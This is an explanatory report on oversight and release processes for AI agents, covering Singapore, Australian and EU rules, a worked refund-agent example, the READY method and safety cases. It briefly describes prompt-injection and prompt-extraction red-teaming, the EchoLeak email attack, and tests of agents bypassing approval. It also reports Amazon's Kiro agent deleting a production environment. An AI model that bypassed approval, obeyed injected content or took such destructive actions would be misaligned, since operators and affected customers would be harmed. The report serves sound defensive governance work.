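Singapore's framework, first published in January 2026 and updated to version 1.5 in May, is based on the principle that organisations remain accountable for what their agents do. IMDA suggests that senior leaders decide which uses to permit and what data an agent may reach, product teams build and test the agent, security teams set protections and run red-teaming, and users follow the rules and report problems. Nobody should be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

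IMDA recommends that a person approve high-stakes actions, irreversible ones such as payments, behaviour that is unusual for the agent, and anything the user has asked to approve. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require a written reason before the person approves or rejects them. If the approver is unreachable, the system should refuse the action.

The framework also recommends auditing the approvers regularly. Organisations can track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take, and look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. These measures require few resources, but a low rejection rate is hard to interpret without planted test cases. The framework is voluntary, and most of its advice is about what organisations "should consider".

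The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, published with five partner agencies, is also voluntary, and its disclaimer states that it is not legal advice. It is firmer about approval, recommending that people approve every high-impact action in advance and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions those are. It also recommends that a request to delete logs wait for human review, and that organisations state in their policies who is legally accountable for the agent and who owns the risk.

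The agencies recommend regularly testing whether an agent can bypass its safeguards, including human approval. These tests would reveal an agent that can make a payment without the clerk seeing a request, but not a clerk who approves every request she sees. An organisation also needs IMDA's test, because either failure lets the payment through.

Australia has stricter wording for its own public sector. The Australian Government states in an addendum to its technical standard for AI that agencies "must" assign human accountability for decisions that result from AI agents. It suggests doing this even when an agent reaches a decision on its own over several steps. Agencies must also keep a person "in the loop", approving actions, or "on the loop", watching and able to intervene. Most of the detailed measures are listed under "this may include", so agencies have considerable freedom in how they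 comply. The measures that cover a system's whole life include human review at key stages and a way for people to intervene in high-risk actions, but no test of how well the reviewers perform. The standard does not cover private companies.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has binding rules on human oversight, but only for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and AI in certain regulated products. An agent that pays suppliers would not normally qualify, but it probably would if the manufacturer also used it to sort applications for warehouse work. According to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, most organisations have opinions about whether their systems are high-risk, but few have a written policy or an approved decision.

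The Act divides oversight between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and safely stop the system. The article does not require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm an identification before anyone acts on it.

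Article 14 also requires that overseers be enabled "to remain aware" of automation bias. This requirement is weak because people can know about a bias and still have it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the programmers missed most of the silent defects despite a warning.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk, and inform people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. The IAPP reports that many teams use an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A chart may show who has authority, but not whether they have the required training or support.

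Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, compared with Shabad's three years. Someone who challenges a job rejection after a year might find that the deployer has lawfully deleted the logs, unless another law requires keeping them longer.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the amending regulation published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A system already in use by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities must make their older systems comply by August 2030. A company that releases a hiring agent in November 2027 and makes no significant changes to its design could therefore avoid these rules indefinitely.

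Lawyers will also have to work out what effective oversight means for an agent that takes dozens of actions an hour. Baum and colleagues argue that an organisation can satisfy Article 14 largely by setting the agent's limits in advance, inspecting its trajectories and revising the limits, with people stepping in when a preset condition is met. Article 14 partly supports this reading because it ties oversight measures to a system's risks, autonomy and context, but no court can settle the question before the duties apply.

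The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to agents, whether or not they are high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, give their own view and demand that a human intervene.

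An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a token signature. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data. A doctor who signed denials at Cigna's reported speed would probably not meet that standard. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. An agent's recommendation could also count as one if the person who receives it nearly always follows it.

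The GDPR protects people, not companies, so a supplier that is a limited company could not use Article 22 to challenge a decision by the manufacturer's agent. A self-employed carpenter might be able to, if the decision affected her seriously enough.

Article 22 may change. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the current law as a general ban with exceptions and objects to a European Commission proposal to make automated decisions easier. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early compromise among member states that appeared to drop the change to Article 22 (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their position on the wider package (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations over the final text come next, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating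 stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing Article 22 applies until they finish.

| Rules or guidance | What people must do | Is it binding? | Must anyone test the oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | Approve high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | No | Recommends audits of the reviewers |
| Guidance from six cyber agencies | Approve high-impact actions in advance | No | Recommends testing whether agents can bypass approval |
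| Australian addendum | Answer for agents' decisions, and approve actions or watch and intervene | Mandatory wording, for government agencies | No test of reviewers among its whole-lifecycle measures |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Oversee high-risk systems, with power to override and stop them | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No express duty |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Review significant automated decisions about people, where an exception allows them | Yes, now | No express duty |

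An organisation could meet every requirement in this table without knowing what share of dangerous actions its reviewers catch. Measuring that share may still be worthwhile, because a company that has to show a regulator or court that its oversight was effective would have a stronger case with results from planted tests than with a training certificate.

### Who decides at the AI developers

Before the manufacturer decides anything, the model's developer has already decided to release it. At the largest developers, senior executives make that decision. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or their appointee then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer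 decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors.

These arrangements identify who makes the decision, and the people involved have authority and access to expert knowledge. The arrangements offer less independence, since a chief executive is also responsible for the company's revenue and competitive position. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that at most AI developers an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop a release. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee. That should help the evaluators find problems, but it does not let them stop a release.

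The developers' frameworks mainly cover severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A model can pass such a review and still be bad at noticing a changed bank account, so the head of finance cannot substitute the developer's decision for her own.

### When several companies share one agent

The manufacturer's agent may depend on a model from one company, a harness from another and a payment tool from a third. IMDA lists six roles in such a chain: model developers, platform providers, tool providers, the companies that build the agent, deployers and end users. One company can have several of these roles. For example, the manufacturer is both builder and deployer if its own engineers build the agent.

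Baum and colleagues assign responsibility according to what went wrong. The person in charge is at fault if they gave the agent inadequate instructions or failed to inspect what it did. The provider is answerable if the instructions were adequate but the system could not represent them or did not follow them. For example, if the head of finance never set a rule for changed bank details, she is at fault. If she set one and the harness did not enforce it, the builder has to explain why.

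She may have to answer in the second case too, because she chose to use the agent. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that a larger share of responsibility for one party leaves less for the others, and hold that both can be fully answerable for the same harm. On this view, neither company can use the other's mistake as an excuse. They treat who pays as a separate question. They also refer to a single provider, but the builder and the model developer are often different companies. If an agent ignores a clear rule, each of them can plausibly blame the other's part of the system.

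The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in which several agents each handle part of a payment approval, their logs are fragmented, and nobody can tell which component or design choice caused a mistake. The Australian Government's addendum suggests naming one person who answers for the outcome. That at least means affected people can get a reply without waiting for the technical investigation.

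Contracts must cover the rest. IMDA advises deployers to agree with their suppliers on terms for security, performance and data protection, and to ask for features such as records of each tool call and a separate identity for every agent. If a supplier will not provide them, the deployer can choose another product or give the agent less access. The manufacturer's bargaining power will vary greatly with the supplier. It may get useful promises from a small company that builds agents for accounts departments, but a large model developer will probably offer its standard terms, which often limit its liability.

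Some people harmed by an agent can also claim under product liability law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets injured people claim compensation without proving that the maker was negligent. It covers injury and damage to private property but not a company's purely financial losses, so it would not help the manufacturer recover a fraudulent payment.

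Paying a fraudster does not normally settle an invoice, so the manufacturer still owes the supplier the €18,000 unless the supplier helped to cause the mistake. The manufacturer would have to pay again and then try to recover the money from the fraudster, its bank, its insurer or the company that built the agent.

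## How do organisations combine tests, red-teaming and sign-off in one release process?

A release process puts tests, red-teaming and human judgement in order, so that each person who can stop an agent sees what the earlier stages found. No single published framework covers every stage, but the available guidance fits together into roughly this sequence:

| Stage | Evidence passed on | Who can stop the release | What would make them stop it |
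|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | A list of what the agent may and may not do | Head of the department that will use it | Nobody can say what a mistake would cost or how to undo it |
| Automated tests | Results for each type of case | Product lead | A result below a threshold set beforehand |
| Red-teaming | Successful attacks, repairs and retests | Security lead | A serious attack that still works |
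| Shadow mode | The agent's decisions on real cases, beside those of staff | Operations manager | Disagreements that nobody can explain |
| Accountability review | Decisions that reviewers could not justify, with causes | The person who answers complaints | A pattern of such decisions |
| Sign-off | The approved version, limits and known weaknesses | The named signer | More remaining risk than she is willing to answer for |
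| Staged release | Errors and complaints from limited use | Operations manager | A rate above the limit for that stage |
| Monitoring | Alerts, appeals and audits | Staff on duty, who can pause the agent | A serious error, or a change that nobody has reviewed |

A small company may give one person several of these roles, but whoever built the agent should not hold them all.

An invented example shows what each stage adds. An online shoe shop receives about 400 claims each working day from customers who say their parcel never arrived, and it wants an agent to decide the claims.

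### Setting the purpose and limits

The shop's head of customer service writes down that the agent may read the claim, the order and the carrier's tracking record, refund up to €150, refuse a claim and write to the customer. Its instructions include the shop's refund policy, with a rule to refuse claims that show signs of repeated abuse. She works out that the shop loses a pair of shoes on a wrongful refund, but nobody works out what a customer loses on a wrongful refusal.

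The amount of checking can depend on how much freedom an agent has. The pharmaceutical company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, sorts its agents into five levels of autonomy. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle get an impact assessment, and the most autonomous get an architecture review and, where appropriate, testing. MSD is also building software to enforce its policies while agents run, and will not allow the higher levels until that software is in place.

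Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of OCBC, limits its agents to narrow tasks. The agents extract information from documents such as tax filings and draft a memo on where a client's wealth came from. They start only when a predefined workflow calls them, and staff make every decision about the client.

Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses a payroll agent whose authority expires and must be renewed every month. Before each payroll, the human resources director issues an authorisation that sets which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. The monthly renewal gives the director a regular chance to notice changes, although it can also become routine.

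### Running the automated tests

The shoe shop's product team runs the agent on 600 old claims and compares its decisions with those of staff. The agent and staff agree on 97% of claims, above the 95% threshold the shop had set. The team loads each claim into an otherwise empty database, which makes the tests easy to repeat but means the agent never sees other claims from the same address.

Tests should also cover how an agent reaches its result. IMDA recommends checking whether the agent follows procedures, calls the right tools in the right order and asks for approval when it should. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring how often agents break constraints and how complete their records are, as well as how often they succeed.

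In one of Singapore's case studies, the property company City Developments wanted to know whether its internal agent would reveal business data to staff who had no right to see it. An outside firm, Knovel Engineering, tested this using seven accounts with different access rights and four kinds of data. For example, a tester with access only to property data might gradually steer the conversation towards a hotel's quarterly revenue. Knovel then compared the answers with what authorised users received. It also gave the agent partly correct versions of its own hidden instructions to see whether it would fill in the rest. This is already a form of red-teaming, and the testing and red-teaming stages often overlap.

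### Red-team results as a condition of release

Microsoft, in *Establish Red Teaming Requirement for New Agent Deployments*, advises organisations to keep every new agent out of production until it passes a red-team scan. The organisation decides which attacks to run, how severe a finding must be to fail the agent, and who reviews the results. An agent that can make financial transactions should face more exhaustive testing than one that answers questions from a fixed set of documents. Developers submit the results to a security team, which blocks the agent if any finding exceeds the severity threshold. The developers must then fix the problem and run the scan again. Administrators can list the agents that have not passed.

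This rule lets the security team block a release and gives it evidence for that decision. Microsoft warns that without such a rule, some teams test their agents and others don't. Because the scan is automated, the organisation should also test high-risk agents with human attackers and held-out attacks.

The shoe shop does both. One tester gets a refund by pasting a forged carrier message into the claim. The developers change the harness so that the agent takes tracking information only from the carrier's own system. The repaired agent resists 40 new attacks, so the security lead has no reason to stop the release.

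### Running in shadow mode

For the next four weeks, the agent receives every real claim, but the harness blocks its refunds and letters. Staff decide the same claims without seeing the agent's decisions.

IMDA advises testing agents in conditions close to real use without prematurely giving them tools that affect the real world. Shadow mode resolves the conflict between these two aims. However, customers never see the agent's letters and cannot reply to them, so the trial of a claim ends if the agent asks the customer for more information.

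Across 8,000 claims, the agent agrees with staff 96% of the time, which again passes the threshold. The operations manager sorts the 320 disagreements by price, product and carrier, and nothing stands out. She cannot sort them by shared address because the shop does not record whether several households share one.

### How to run an accountability review

The reviewers should include the people who would have to explain the decisions. At the shop, these are the complaints manager and a clerk who has handled claims for years. Huo and colleagues recommend that domain experts and the agent's developers read a sample of trajectories together to find recurring failures. The developers can explain what a tool did, but they should not decide whether a reason is good enough to give a customer.

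How the reviewers choose the sample strongly affects whether they find a fault. In the shop's trial, the agent refused 550 of the 8,000 claims, and 70 of those refusals will turn out to share one unjustifiable cause. A random sample of 100 trajectories would contain about one of the 70, and would have about a 40% chance of containing none. A random sample of 100 refusals would contain about 13. The reviewers therefore read 100 refusals, and add 30 refunds in case the agent has been too generous.

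For each refusal, the complaints manager reads the trajectory and the letter, then writes down what she would tell the customer on the phone. She organises her answer around the questions about authority, reasons, evidence, appeal and remedy. The clerk does the same separately, and then they compare notes. If they disagree about a case, the policy may be unclear.

In 13 cases, the complaints manager cannot write an explanation she would be willing to give the claimant. The agent refused these claims because of repeated claims from the same address, and the clerk recognises the addresses as a care home, a hostel and two student halls. The agent had treated everyone in each building as one household. The refusals follow the policy as written, but the manager can't tell a care home resident that she will lose her money because another resident lost a parcel in March.

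The developers rerun the 13 cases without the neighbours' claims, and 12 now end in a refund, which is good evidence that they have found the cause. They then search all 8,000 claims for addresses with many surnames. The agent refused 84 of 240 claims from such addresses (35%), while staff refused 14 (6%).

The final decisions alone would not have revealed the cause. In tests by Google and Singapore government agencies, an agent that helped people apply for social assistance often included personal details it should have left out. In its recorded reasoning, the agent sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes treated everything it had received as required. The testers could then write more specific instructions. But recorded reasoning may not reflect how an agent reached its decision, so the shop was right to test the cause by changing the facts.

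### What the review changes

The complaints manager stops the release, and the shop makes three changes.

The shop narrows the agent's authority so that it can still pay refunds of up to €150 but can only propose refusals, which a clerk approves or rejects. Without the 70 bad refusals, that leaves about 24 proposals a day to review. The developers also change the lookup tool so that it returns only the claimant's own history. This hides cases where several claims come from one address, which is sometimes a sign of fraud. The shop accepts that it will pay some false claims, and a fraud analyst checks address patterns each week.

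The shop also adds an automated test of 300 pairs of claims. The claims in each pair are identical except that one customer lives in a house and the other in a shared building where other people have made claims. The agent must treat both alike. If it does so in all 300 pairs, the difference probably affects no more than about 1% of similar claims.

Finally, the shop lets customers appeal. Every refusal letter gives the actual reason and a telephone number. A clerk who did not make the original decision reviews the claim within five working days and can pay it immediately. Few customers may appeal, as Cigna expected of its own customers, so the complaints manager also reopens 20 random refusals each month.

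### READY tests the agent and its reviewers together

The person who signs the release still has to decide how much of the agent's work people should check. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for this called Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), which evaluates an agent together with an oversight policy. The resulting "deployment profile" gives the reliability of the combination, the share of work that goes to people, the cost and, where some errors are worse than others, the risk of severe ones. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, a company that sells data and evaluation services.

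The case study is an audit of old hospital records. In one scenario, the agent must decide whether an intensive care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It has to find the time of the scan, the patient's normal level of creatinine (a waste product that the kidneys remove) and the later creatinine readings. It then checks whether the patient was already on dialysis, applies a clinical standard and cites its evidence. It answers yes, no, too little data or medically ambiguous, and states how confident it is.

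The oversight policy is a confidence threshold, τ. The hospital accepts verdicts at or above the threshold and sends the others to a clinician. The reliability of the combination is

R(τ) = c(τ) × a(τ) + (1 − c(τ)) × aₕ

Here c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the share of those that the agent gets right, and aₕ is the share of reviewed cases that end with the right verdict. If running the agent costs kₘ per case and a review costs kₕ, the average cost is

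C(τ) = kₘ + kₕ × (1 − c(τ))

The researchers split 750 cases at random into two halves. They use one half to find the cheapest threshold that reaches the target reliability plus a margin of five percentage points, then test that threshold unchanged on the other half. The policy qualifies only if the 95% lower confidence bound on its reliability reaches the target. The margin is necessary because a threshold chosen for doing well on one set of cases tends to do worse on the next. Across the targets they tried, 95% of policies qualified with the margin and 46% without it.

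They tested 16 systems, and these four show the range of results with a target of 76%:

| System | Accuracy alone | Cases sent to people | Combined reliability | Lower bound | Lowest reviewer accuracy at which it qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | Does not qualify |
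| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more human review because its stated confidence is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. GLM-5.2 is more accurate than either, but it fails because its lower bound is below the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, and the only threshold that worked sent every case to a clinician.

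For Sonnet 5, the calculation is 0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.9, or 0.856. At these rates, clinicians would see 111 of the 375 test cases, and the agent would get 43 of the other 264 wrong without anyone checking. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the hospital does with the audits. The case study counts all wrong verdicts equally, although READY lets an organisation add a limit on severe errors.

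The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption by Chatrath and colleagues that human review would produce the right verdict 90% of the time. No clinician reviewed the cases. The assumption also caps the combined reliability at 90%, and to reach the 85% target, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to people. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if reviewers were right only 68% of the time, but GPT-5.6 Luna would need them to be right 89% of the time. In the experiments on human approval, people caught between about 14% and 60% of dangerous or excessive actions. Clinicians working through a patient's record have a different task and may do much better, but a hospital should measure their accuracy before relying on it.

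The method takes little work when people step in only after the agent has finished, because researchers can try many thresholds on the same saved trajectories. If a person can correct the agent halfway through, the rest of the run changes, so researchers have to run or simulate it again for each policy.

READY also depends on what the organisation counts as success. If the shoe shop had counted every decision that followed its written policy as a success, its agent could have qualified while refusing care home residents. The definition of success can include rules about how the agent reaches a decision, but someone has to think of those rules first.

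### Readiness checklists and safety cases

Two other proposals from 2026 cover more of the organisation than READY does, with less statistical precision. Bousetouane's index, published in July, gives an agent four scores out of 100. They cover its behaviour in tests (E), the quality of its instructions and other context (Q), its compliance with rules (C) and the organisation's control over it (G). With equal weights, the overall score is

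(E × Q × C × G)^(1/4)

With this formula, a single low score lowers the index more than it would lower an ordinary average. An agent with three scores of 95 and one of 20 has an average of 76 but an index of only 64. Some problems, including a critical safety failure and missing compliance evidence, block the release whatever the score. These hard blocks are the most useful part of the index, because good performance elsewhere cannot make up for such a failure. In tests in healthcare and finance, the index helped to separate riskier from safer configurations, but Bousetouane's company makes the software that calculates it.

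Under Huo and colleagues' August checklist, an organisation should be able to record trajectories before release, know the likely failures in its own field, set acceptance criteria, test the whole workflow in a realistic environment, and have plans for human oversight and for undoing damage. Later items cover monitoring, reports from users and how thorough the testing was. The checklist would have given the shoe shop a reason to read trajectories with a claims clerk. But it has no overall score, no pass marks and no rule on who may stop a release, so a team could answer yes to every question after doing very little.

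A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The shop's case might argue that the agent can decide missing-parcel claims without treating customers worse than staff do. Narrower claims would support this, such as that the agent resists forged carrier messages and treats shared and single addresses alike. Each would come with its evidence and assumptions, so a critic could see which parts have little support. Before the review, the shop would have had no evidence for the claim about addresses, but it might not have thought to include that claim.

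Chen proposes a safety case for a deployment's rules, based on games in which three agents risked elimination. Because the safest rule varied between models, the safety case certifies a provisional set of rules for only one setting and one group of models. It also states the remaining risks and what the organisation must monitor.

The shop could combine these methods by using READY to decide how many claims people should check, treating an unexplained pattern of refusals as a hard block, and setting out the whole argument in a safety case. For a low-risk agent, the checklist alone may be enough.

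### Signing off and releasing in stages

The shop's operations director receives the results of every stage, including the complaints manager's original objection and the fixes that followed. She signs off on one version of the agent and one set of limits.

Companies that buy an agent often have less information about its safety. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 prominent agents that academic researchers published in February 2026, found that the developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and that 23 agents had no published information on outside testing. A buyer can ask for the results privately, run its own tests or give the agent less authority.

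The shop starts by giving the agent one claim in ten. After a month, it will raise this to half of all claims if clerks reject fewer than 10% of the agent's proposed refusals and if the agent refuses customers at shared addresses no more often than staff did. The operations manager can pause the agent or return it to the previous stage without asking the director, but only the director can expand its use.

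Singapore's Government Technology Agency, GovTech, released coding agents in a similar way. In October 2025, it gave its own employees two agents for use only on non-critical systems with less sensitive data. It did not allow connections to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking agents to other software. Meanwhile, it built central logging, set up a controlled way to connect approved tools and red-teamed the safeguards. IMDA's case study describes a second phase, just beginning, that will extend the agents to other government agencies and then to outside contractors.

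Frequent approval requests were a burden in the first phase, so GovTech also let users run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment where some commands need no approval. The case study does not specify what results GovTech required before moving to the second phase, or whether any incidents occurred.

Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) describe four stages of autonomy in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*. An agent first only advises, then works alongside people, then carries out limited tasks under review, and finally acts on its own within set policies. They say progress should depend on demonstrated reliability but give no thresholds. An organisation should write its own thresholds before the first stage, because once an agent is saving money, it is tempting to count any result as a success.

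### Reopening the decision

IMDA recommends deciding in advance what will trigger a new review. Triggers can include a new model or tool, a change in the business, worse performance or a change in the law. Minor changes can have a lighter review, while a new model or more autonomy may need a full one. IMDA counts refining a prompt as a minor change, which seems risky because the shoe shop's problem came from a single phrase about repeated abuse.

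READY has more precise rules about what to repeat after a change. If an organisation changes only its target or its estimate of review costs, it can recalculate from the existing results. If it changes the definition of success, it can rescore old trajectories if they contain the necessary information. If the agent, its tools or the kinds of case change, it has to run the agent again. The shop could therefore add equal treatment of shared addresses to its definition of success and rescore the trajectories from the four weeks of shadow mode without another trial.

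A new data source can also let attackers in. Qi and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in 2025. An attacker's specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. If the shoe shop later lets its agent read customers' emails, earlier red-team results will be of little use in judging whether such an attack would work.

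Some agents also change without anyone releasing a new version. Huo and colleagues recommend turning lessons from past trajectories into instructions or skills the agent can reuse, but warn that these lessons can be wrong or contradict each other. An organisation that allows this should treat each batch of lessons as a change and rerun its tests before the agent uses them.

In month five, the shop's supplier replaces the model. The new one passes the original tests but treats 11 of the 300 pairs differently. It flags the words "care of reception" in an address as a discrepancy. The product lead blocks the update, and the old model stays in use until the developers fix the problem.

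### Adding human approval after an incident

Organisations often add a human check only after something has gone wrong. In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption to one of the company's cloud services in December 2025, after it deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, saying an engineer had broader permissions than expected. It said it had since introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

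In March, the newspaper reported that, after a series of outages, an Amazon executive had told staff in its retail business that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed the link to AI, saying that only one of the incidents under review had involved AI tools and none had involved code written by AI. In October, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) announced a revised guideline for the company's software engineers, which stresses the outcome of their work over the tools they use. The guideline is consistent with Amazon's account of the outages but does not settle who should approve a risky change.

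If excessive permissions caused the December interruption, reducing them is the more direct fix, and peer review is a useful second safeguard. A rule that applies only to AI-assisted changes is also hard to enforce once engineers use AI for much of their work. A better rule would depend on what a change could damage, regardless of whether AI helped write it.

### Do gates slow release or become paperwork?

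Gates slow releases, as DORA found with formal outside approval of software changes. At the shoe shop, shadow mode takes four weeks, and the review and repairs take perhaps two more. The process prevents about 70 unjustifiable refusals every four weeks, or some 900 a year. A shorter process would be enough for a company whose agent books meeting rooms, because it would gain much less from the same delay.

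A careful release can be fairly quick. Dayos used risk scoring and still fully replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days. GovTech's staged release let some developers use coding agents while the agency was still building the controls for everyone else. Neither organisation reports what would have happened without these precautions, so it is unclear how much they improved safety.

Keeping a release gate from becoming a formality is harder. Hembree (2026) reports in *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails* that Amazon's top security engineer considers human approval a broken model because people are inconsistent. That objection is strongest when people repeatedly approve single actions. Release decisions are rare enough for people to give them proper attention, although they may still copy their answers from the previous review.

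Studies of surgical checklists have had mixed results. In 2009, a study of eight hospitals around the world found that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when staff began using a checklist from the World Health Organization. Ontario later required its hospitals to use surgical checklists. A 2014 study of 101 of them found no significant fall in deaths, although the hospitals reported using the checklists in nearly all operations. The Ontario hospitals had a lower death rate to begin with, and the first study may have overstated the benefit. Some teams also probably ticked the boxes without having the conversations that the checklist was meant to start.

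Safety cases can fail in the same way. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed key dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and the work had become a paperwork exercise.

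An organisation can test whether its own process has developed the same problem. The shoe shop has kept the version of the agent that refused care home residents. Next year, it could show that version's trajectories to reviewers who have never seen them and see whether anyone stops the release.
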